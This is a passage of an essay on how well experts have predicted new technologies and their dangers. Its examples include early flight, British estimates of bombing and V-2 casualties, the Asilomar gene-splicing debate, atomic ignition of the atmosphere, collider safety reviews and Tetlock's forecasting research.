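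Newcomb's objection about landing was out of date when he made it. He told readers that a flying machine would drop like a wounded bird if its engine stopped, but glider pilots had already been landing without engines. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, and the Wrights made hundreds more in 1902. Langley had also flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile in 1896, five years before Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer.

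Newcomb also argued from history. He compared flight to squaring the circle, an equally old ambition, and observed that people had not spent centuries seeking the great inventions of the nineteenth century, such as the telegraph. He also recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite, although scientists had called the idea absurd. The example is useful because collections of famous wrong predictions leave out the cases where sceptics were right. But the comparison with geometry was poor, because mathematicians had proved that squaring the circle is impossible, while birds show that something heavier than air can fly. Newcomb replied that a man weighs more than any flying bird and that machines have no muscles, which are reasons to doubt that people could fly but not to call it impossible.

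Newcomb applied his law more successfully to airships. A craft that floats gains from size, because doubling its dimensions multiplies its lift by eight and its air resistance by only four. He thought that a very large airship might travel much faster than an Atlantic liner, though he doubted that it could compete with ships for passengers and freight. German airships were carrying passengers across the Atlantic by 1928, but they never carried more than a small share of the traffic.

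Doubting the aeroplane was more defensible in 1901 than five years later. In his most quoted sentence on flight, from his 1906 book, Newcomb called the case against long flights with known materials and forces as complete as a physical demonstration can be. Wilbur Wright had already flown 24 miles in the autumn of 1905. Newcomb still had doubts in September 1908, and *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, contrasted them with the public's belief that flight was making great progress.

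### The people who had tried to fly

Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who had built railway bridges, collected the results of other people's flying experiments. In 1896 he tested gliders on the shore of Lake Michigan and braced one like a bridge, a method the Wrights borrowed. He believed people would fly, and he encouraged the brothers when few others did. He was less good at foreseeing how aeroplanes would be used. In a survey from March 1904, which Today in Science History reprints, he expected them to be fast and to be used in sport, but not to become commercial carriers.

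Langley, an astronomer and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had much the same scientific standing as Newcomb. Unlike Newcomb, he had spent years measuring the forces on wings and had flown models, and he was sure that a person could fly. The War Department gave him $50,000 to build a full-sized machine. His assistant Charles Manly produced an engine that gave about 52 horsepower, more than four times the power of the Wrights' engine, but weighed only slightly more. The machine crashed on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

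Langley blamed the launching gear for the first crash, while later critics thought the frame too weak. He had kept the layout of his successful models and made it much larger, which is close to the case Newcomb's law covers. He had also put Manly, who had never flown anything, into an untried machine and launched him off the roof of a houseboat. The Wrights practised on gliders first and learned to steer before they added an engine. Kelly, their authorised biographer, reports that they spent less than $1,000.

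Even so, the Wrights were poor judges of when it would happen. In the summer of 1901, their glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur recalled in a 1908 banquet speech that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, yet the brothers flew two years later. He said he had distrusted himself ever since and avoided all predictions. He may have embellished the story, but what the brothers did next is better documented. They built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 miniature wings and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Wilbur's experience helped him see which figures to check, even though it did not help him predict when people would fly.

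Many people kept deferring to the sceptics after the Wrights had flown. In 1904 and 1905 the brothers flew over a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, beside a road and an electric railway, and passengers came to the offices of the Dayton *Daily News* to ask why it printed nothing about the flights. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor, Dan Kumler, told Kelly. Kelly thinks that articles like Newcomb's influenced the public through editors, who saw no reason to print news of something they believed was impossible. He gives no direct evidence that the Dayton editors had read Newcomb, and earlier failures such as Langley's may have been enough to make them doubt the reports.

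### How many people would bombs kill?

Once aeroplanes could carry bombs, officials had to judge how much harm bombing would do. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, traces the British estimate back to the First World War in *The Expected Attack* (1950), a chapter of his *Problems of Social Policy*. In 1917–18 German aeroplanes made sixteen night raids on London, killing 270 people and injuring 818. The Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, believed 21 tons of bombs had fallen. They divided the 1,088 casualties by 21 tons, got 52 and rounded it to 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths.

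British planners estimated in 1924 that an enemy could drop 100 tons of bombs on Britain on the first day of a war. The estimate was 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 tons a day in 1937, but planners kept assuming 50 casualties per ton. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on war planning, assumed a sixty-day attack that might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At that rate, the casualties imply about 36,000 tons of bombs.

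Titmuss reports in *Arithmetic of Stress* that about 60,000 civilians in Britain died from enemy attack in all of the Second World War. The Germans dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the country, roughly twice what the forecast implied, though over five years and often on places with few people. In night raids on large cities, where the old multiplier should have been most accurate, a ton of high explosive killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, an actual rate of 15 to 20 casualties per ton.

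| | Forecast in the 1930s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50, later 72 | 15–20 in night raids on large cities |
| Bombs on London | about 10,000 tons in a fortnight | less than that in the whole war |

The casualties-per-ton multiplier had been weak from the start, and Titmuss lists its flaws in a footnote to *The Expected Consequences*. Two raids had caused more than 40% of the casualties. Britain's own anti-aircraft shells had caused 130, and a rush for a shelter had caused 28. The official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5, not 21. Excluding those 158 casualties and using the higher tonnage lowers the rate to 38 per ton, still about twice the true figure. The Air Staff also assumed that the rate would stay constant, although people leave a city under attack and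 those who remain take shelter.

Better figures existed, including the average of 16 casualties per ton for First World War raids across the whole country. The Air Staff reasonably preferred the London figure because London was more crowded. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the rate to 72, after reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. About six months later the Home Office received data on almost all the raids on Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War, which averaged 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell whether everyone who needed that figure ever saw it.

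Psychiatrists' predictions were no better. In 1938 a committee of eminent psychiatrists from London hospitals suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and similar conditions in six months. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that he had seen no marked increase in such conditions during the civil war. There was no marked increase in London during the bombing either. Almost everyone overlooked the danger of homelessness, though the bombs drove about 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed.

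Fewer people died than forecast partly because the forecasts of mass death led the government to plan the evacuation of cities and the building of shelters, both of which saved lives. Germany also didn't attack London in force until a year into the war. Titmuss adds that officials had a duty to consider the worst, and that the Air Staff knew their figures were speculative. The caveats were lost as the figures passed between departments. By 1937 most senior civil officials who used the multiplier did not know where it came from, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute it.

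The Air Staff were insiders who knew about aircraft but not about what explosions do to a city. Few people in Britain could have known much about that, because the government had refused to pay for the research. When scientists began to study it, they were tempted to claim too much. In June 1940 J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood forecast the damage and casualties from a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry, and a government publication later reported that the real raid had matched their forecast exactly. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as Bernal and Garwood had assumed, so if the totals did match, each bomb did about twice the predicted harm.

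### The dispute over the V-2

In April 1943 the British chiefs of staff considered reports that Germany was building a long-range rocket, and Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, took charge of the investigation. Photographs of Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast, showed two objects about forty feet long and seven feet wide. According to *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of the history of the Royal Air Force, scientists could not see how anything that size could fly unless the Germans had found a fuel with at least twice the energy of cordite, the solid explosive in British rockets.

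Lord Cherwell (the physicist Frederick Lindemann), who advised Winston Churchill on science, did not believe in the rocket. Neither did Alwyn Crow, who ran Britain's work on cordite rockets and was the obvious person to ask. Their doubts rested on a sound calculation. A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel inside its own casing, so the whole casing has to withstand the pressure. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, a steel casing of the size in the photographs would be about two inches thick and weigh about twenty tons, and the loaded rocket would weigh about forty. Twenty tons of fuel could not send that much steel very far.

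A liquid-fuel rocket keeps its fuel in thin tanks and pumps it into a small combustion chamber, and only the chamber has to be strong. The rocket in the photographs, which the Germans called the A-4 and later the V-2, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Basil Collier, the official historian of Britain's air defences, gives its weight in *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* as nearly 13 tons, of which about 9 tons were alcohol and oxygen. The difference matters because of the rocket equation:

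final speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight when the fuel is gone)

The ratio is about 40 to 20 for the imaginary cordite rocket and about 13 to 4 for the V-2, which gives logarithms of 0.69 and 1.18. Even with the same exhaust speed, the V-2 would travel 1.7 times as fast. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it would go nearly three times as far, if we ignore air resistance and gravity during the burn.

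The idea of a liquid-fuel rocket was already public. The American physicist Robert Goddard had proposed liquid fuels in a 1919 paper, launched a rocket that burned petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926, and published another paper on the subject in 1936. In Britain, Isaac Lubbock and Geoffrey Gollin, engineers at the oil company Shell, were testing a liquid-fuel rocket in Sussex by 1942 (Wilcock, 1992, *Obituary* of Gollin). They told the government that the objects at Peenemünde could be rockets with a range of more than 200 miles.

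Lindemann was not persuaded. The RAF officer Bryan Hunt writes in *Lost In Space*, his history of the V-2 campaign, that Lindemann was convinced no single-stage liquid-fuel rocket could fly 150 to 200 miles, and expected the Germans to fire any such weapon from an enormous tube. British and American bombers spent months attacking sites in France where such launchers might be. In October 1943 Lindemann still expected the rocket to turn out to be a "mare's nest", a discovery that proves to be nothing. The CIA's review of *The Mare's Nest*, David Irving's book about the affair, attributes this to Lindemann's jealousy of Sandys. Irving later became notorious for distorting historical evidence, and Lindemann had technical reasons for doubt that did not depend on jealousy.

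He also had a good economic argument. According to Hunt, he could not believe Germany would spend so much on an inaccurate and inefficient weapon while it was losing the war. He was right about the V-2's flaws, but Germany built it anyway. Bohr made a similar mistake in 1939 when he doubted that any country would devote itself to separating uranium.

Reginald Jones, a former student of Lindemann's who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, believed early on that the German rocket was real, though he was not a rocket engineer. He worked from photographs, agents' reports and decoded German messages, and in 1944 from the wreckage of rockets that had gone astray in Sweden and Poland. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September 1944.

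The people who were right about the rocket badly overestimated its danger. Lubbock and Gollin thought it could carry a ten-ton warhead, and so, according to Hunt, did Jones at first. The actual warhead weighed one ton. Officials calculated that rockets with ten-ton warheads landing on London every hour for a month would kill 108,000 people, or 150 per rocket. In July 1944 the Home Secretary, whose ministry expected more than 100,000 deaths a month, urged the Cabinet to evacuate a million people. In the whole campaign, which lasted under seven months, 1,054 rockets landed on British soil and killed about 2,700 people, fewer than three per rocket. The officials' estimate of deaths per month was about 260 times too high. The error in warhead weight accounts for a factor of ten, the rate of fire for a factor of between four and five, and deaths per ton of explosive for a factor of about six.

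The German engineers understood the rocket best, but they got its timing wrong. In the spring of 1942 Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the programme, proposed launching 5,000 rockets a year at England. The first fell more than two years later, and Germany fired little more than 3,000 at all its targets during the war.

### What the better judges had in common

In these disputes, rank and scientific fame were poor guides to who was right about what could be built. Newcomb and Langley were both celebrated astronomers, yet they disagreed. Lindemann advised Churchill, but Lubbock and Gollin, who worked for an oil company, judged the rocket better. The better judges had practical experience with the relevant technique. Chanute and the Wrights had flown gliders, Langley had flown models, and Lubbock and Gollin had fired a liquid-fuel rocket. Jones, the exception, had evidence about the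 German rocket itself, which made general arguments about rockets less important.

A person's field, broadly defined, was also a poor guide to whom to trust. Crow specialized in rockets and Melville in engines. An official in 1943 who wanted to defer to a rocket expert would reasonably have chosen Crow, and would have been wrong. The official could have seen that Lubbock's experience was more relevant only by already knowing that the German rocket might use liquid fuel.

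An outsider could still have asked the sceptics what their calculations assumed. Newcomb's assumed a machine of one unchanging design, and Lindemann's and Crow's assumed a rocket that burns solid fuel inside a steel case. Bell and Lubbock each named the assumption and described a way round it. A sceptic who can't explain why the alternative would fail has shown only that one method won't work. Asking about assumptions is less useful for testing enthusiasts' claims, because an alternative that nobody can yet rule out may still fail, as Langley's machine did.

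Practical experience helped much less in predicting dates, and hardly at all in predicting the number of deaths. Wilbur Wright expected to wait fifty years for human flight, and Dornberger expected his rockets too soon. The Air Staff and the rocket investigators both estimated deaths by multiplying two uncertain numbers, and both had picked high values. Estimating deaths required knowing how bombs affect crowded streets and how people protect themselves, which pilots and rocket engineers had not learned from their work.

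## Who has judged the dangers of new science well?

The bombing and rocket forecasts were most wrong about the number of deaths. Three other cases were almost entirely about harm. Biologists asked whether spliced genes could start an epidemic, bomb designers asked whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire, and physicists asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. None of these disasters has happened, which proves little by itself, but later experiments and calculations give a fair idea of how large each danger was.

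### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg about Berg's plan to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack feared the combination might cause cancer in people, and that he and a colleague drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed the worry at first, but talked it over with colleagues and gave up that part of the work.

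By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found an easy way to join DNA from different sources, known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. Boyer and Cohen were among the signers, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, so they were asking for limits on a technique they had invented. Everyone complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a look back by two of the organisers.

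In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the years after the meeting. Berg chose the guests, and nearly all of them were molecular biologists. Many people in that field had learned only the basics of handling dangerous microbes.

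Whether an altered gut bacterium could cause an epidemic is a question about infection, but few of the guests had worked on epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, of Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, was one of those who had. When a panel proposed elaborate restrictions on experiments with bacteria, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and a British colleague, William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria. The panel's report contained similar reasoning, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to take it in.

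Knowledge of microbes did not always make people less worried. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with SV40 hybrids, thought his panel's proposals were too lax and wrote a minority report alone.

On the last morning the organisers proposed that most work should resume under safeguards, while some experiments should wait. Only four or five people voted against this, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted to end the pause without such strict rules. The night before, a panel of lawyers had described how courts and government agencies might hold scientists liable for accidents. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves.

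Specialists in infection had more influence over what came next. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, participants concluded that K-12 was not a serious epidemic hazard. That October, Berg wrote that the evidence did not support his original fear, citing the nearly unanimous view of infectious disease experts. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had responded to the 1974 letter with a sixteen-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions, but three years later he regarded experiments with K-12 as harmless (Curtiss 1977).

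In January 1978 virologists met at Ascot, in England, and concluded that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less dangerous. The NIH relaxed its rules that December. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) also describes a direct test by the European Molecular Biology Organization. Its researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to other DNA and measured how well the combinations infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as polyoma DNA alone.

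These biologists had an interest in looser rules. EMBO worried that strict rules would leave European laboratories behind American ones, and in 1974 some Europeans had suspected the Americans of halting research to protect their lead. The organisers of the Ascot meeting did not formally invite Britain's advisory group on genetic manipulation, which included laboratory workers and members of the public. In late 1979 critics of relaxing the rules further pointed out that supposedly disabled strains of *E. coli* had survived in people at higher levels than predicted.

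The later record still supports the lower estimate. Berg and Singer report that after twenty years and millions of experiments, nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technique. If each experiment had carried a three-in-a-million risk of an accident, the chance of a million experiments without one would have been only about 5%. The record is therefore evidence that the average risk was low, but it is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which scientists avoided or did under strict containment.

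### What Asilomar left out

The risk estimate that fell was for accidents, not weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting that recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that they would not discuss that use. The panel on bacteria wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use, but the organisers left that out. As Cobb points out, the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with the technique. Matthew Meselson, an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, was not at the meeting, and Cobb found no sign that Berg had considered inviting him.

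Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, complained in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. Nobody from the group attended, and the participants did not formally discuss the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the final statement, thought ecologists should have been there.

Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left out ethical and legal questions because time was short and uses such as altering human genes were still remote. This is a reasonable defence for leaving out human genetic engineering. It is weaker for weapons, which the organisers considered a serious danger, although a statement from the California meeting would hardly have stopped a secret Soviet programme.

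### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark.

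Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the best-known calculation in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every collision produced a reaction and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a deliberately high figure. Hot air loses energy mainly through the radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

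The result is a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

The 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the ratio of the energy hot air would lose to the energy its fusing nitrogen would release. The reaction can spread only if this ratio falls below 1. The ratio shrinks as the air gets hotter, but the lowest value in the report is about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. To start a self-sustaining reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. This would take the energy from more than a thousand tons of completely fissioned material, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Electrons in a ball that size would also lose more energy to the light passing through it. No bomb of the time could come close to creating these conditions, so the figure of 1.6 does not mean that the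 world had a narrow escape in 1945.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, confirmed that neither the air nor the sea could sustain the reaction. The sea would burn only if it had twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

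It is less clear how good the calculations made before the first test were. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater then, because the physicists were extrapolating further from what they knew. He was also arguing that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air, which gave him a reason to make the earlier case look weaker by comparison.

Because the wartime work was secret, only people inside the project could check it. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, raised the question again before an underwater test in 1946. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned physicists had been careless.

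Bomb designers were less reliable on another question about fusion. In 1954, those at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. They made this mistake even though they understood the physics and knew that an error could be dangerous. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

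### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Walter Wagner, a reader of *Scientific American*, asked whether it might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a leading particle physicist, replied that it would not, but he mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet", which is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

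Wilczek called this "not plausible", but the press took it up. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, describes how the laboratory's director then asked four physicists to review the danger. One was Wilczek, and another, Wit Busza, led an experiment that was waiting for the collider to start.

The four-author *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that known physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe at the collider and gave no reason for delay. It gave theoretical grounds for thinking that dangerous strangelets could not exist or that the collider could not make them. It also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, often with more energy than any collider can give.

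The comparison with the Moon has a weakness. A strangelet made there by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass through without reacting, while two beams that meet head-on could leave one almost at rest. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Some strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and blow them up. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe to calculate that RHIC's chance of causing a disaster was below two in a billion per year, a limit they called "safe and stringent".

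Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, was not satisfied with the Brookhaven review. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he noted that the reviewers had changed their position in a later version of their paper. They now conceded that if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, none of the arguments from cosmic rays would hold, and they said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable.

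Kent developed that last point in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). A limit of two in a billion per year comes to two in a hundred million over RHIC's planned ten years. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, that is an expected 120 deaths, and nobody would approve a physics experiment with that expected toll. The real risk could be far below the limit, and Kent accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against strangelets convincing. But expertise in particle physics does not help anyone decide how much risk to impose on other people, and Kent objected that physicists had called a number safe without comparing it with the standards society applies to other dangers.

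CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, faced a similar dispute over its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Under some theories, the LHC could make tiny black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had seen a black hole evaporate, and two physicists had suggested using a collider to test whether it happens.

In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that several separate theories imply that small black holes evaporate. They added that if the black holes don't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers still observe. Mangano worked at CERN and helped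 to write the laboratory's official *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which cites their paper.

Nearly everyone who could check these arguments had a stake in the answer. Following them takes years of work in particle physics, and people who have done that work usually want to see what the machine will find. CERN might have gained from a delay at its American rival, but it was planning the same kind of collisions itself. The reviewers also had good reason to get the answer right, since a disaster would have harmed them too. Their stake in the experiments is more likely to have affected how hard they looked for mistakes and how confidently they wrote than to have made them hide a danger they believed in.

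### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, found a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because however common they were, nobody would be alive on a destroyed planet to notice. They got around this selection effect by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. The same selection effect makes it less reassuring that RHIC and the LHC have since run for years without incident.

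Ord and colleagues use this case to make a general point. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(X|A) is the probability in the report. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the report contains a serious mistake.

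Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and assumes that if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

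A more impressive calculation would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the total by only about 0.1%. The two assumed numbers matter much more:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance |
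|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 11 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

There is some evidence about the first column. In one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The argument from exploding stars has around thirty steps, and if each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. None of these figures comes from collider safety reports, which physicists check more carefully than most papers, but an error rate as low as one in a billion would still be very surprising.

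Hardly anything is known about the second column. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed and supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question.

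That seems too severe, because most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean that the danger is real. Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious one, and the estimated risk was still tiny after they corrected it. A strangelet disaster would also require several unlikely things to be true, whatever errors the reviewers had made. But readers can't get this reassurance from the reported figure, because they have to judge separately how likely the disaster would be if the report were wrong.

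Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. They say there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more worrying than holding on to it. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their argument was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate would be about one in ten million.

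A second, independent argument reduces the danger of relying on a flawed one, so the layers of argument in Giddings and Mangano's paper are valuable. But they are not fully independent, because the same two people wrote them all and could have made the same mistake in more than one place.

### Do insiders play risk down and outsiders exaggerate it?

Insiders were often the first to warn of a danger. Pollack and Berg did so about recombinant DNA, Teller about a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, and Wilczek, unintentionally, about strangelets. They knew what their colleagues were about to try and could imagine how it might go wrong. The biologists at Asilomar also overestimated the danger of accidents and slowed their own research as a result, which is evidence against the idea that insiders always play down risk.

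Asilomar only partly contradicts that idea. The biologists expected to administer the restrictions they chose, and some lobbied to loosen them once they became a burden. They also set aside the one danger that another government was already working to create. The evidence on accidents favoured looser rules, so it is hard to tell how much self-interest influenced the biologists. The collider reviewers fit the idea better. Their conclusion was probably right, but their first arguments did not justify the certainty they claimed.

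Some outsiders exaggerated the dangers. Wagner sued to stop both colliders, and no judge stopped either one. But Anderson, an outsider to gene splicing, thought it less dangerous than the insiders did, and Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found real faults in the collider reviews without predicting a disaster. Each of these better critics knew about one part of the question that the insiders had not studied much, such as how gut infections spread or how to reason about evidence that only survivors can see.

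In 1975, Berg could have found more people like Anderson, without knowing their views in advance, by asking which scientists study epidemics. Such people are harder to find for strangelets, which only physicists study. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the experts into two teams, one to estimate the risk and the other to try to show that the danger is real. The second team would probably consist of physicists who want the machine to run, but their job would be to find mistakes.

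## Do specialists forecast better than generalists over long periods?

People put remarks like Rutherford's "moonshine" and Newcomb's insect-sized flying machine in collections of failed predictions. These collections are poor evidence about experts in general, because the compilers choose predictions for being wrong and leave out the sceptics who were right. The histories of atomic energy, aircraft and rockets show how able people came to make wrong predictions, but not how often able people make them.

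Enthusiasts' failures are just as easy to collect. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* mentions underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, but it also cites wireless telephones, whose success surprised even some of their promoters. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasting in 2019 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that most arguments about whether it can work rest on a few examples like these, either forecasts that look prescient or ones that failed badly. A fair test has to score every forecast in a set chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out.

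### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored about 82,000 forecasts by 284 experts. Typical forecasts were about whether a party would still have its majority two elections later, or whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over five years. The experts were little more accurate on questions in their own fields than on questions outside them. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes leaders will fall and policies will change about as often as they have in the past.

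The visitors were highly educated people who followed world affairs. The study therefore suggests that specialist knowledge adds little to political forecasting once someone is well informed. It is not evidence that a person picked at random would do as well.

Many people have exaggerated how badly the experts did. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, blame reviewers eager to expose false expertise, and cite a 2012 *New York Times* article called "Political scientists are lousy forecasters". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, wrote that many of the experts did "worse than random chance". Tetlock and his co-authors deny that the study showed experts to be no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

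They also deny that it showed forecasting to be futile beyond three or five years, since it had almost no data on longer periods. Tetlock himself had encouraged that reading by writing in a later book that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected.

The best evidence in favour of generalists covers even shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to compete in it. Each year they called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of those kept the status the following year, so their success was not mainly luck. Kokotajlo quotes a claim that the project did 25 or 30% better than a prediction market in which professional analysts with access to secret information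 bet on outcomes. But most of the questions concerned events less than a year away. Superforecasters were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead, which suggests that their accuracy declines slowly as they forecast further ahead, but nobody has measured it over decades.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

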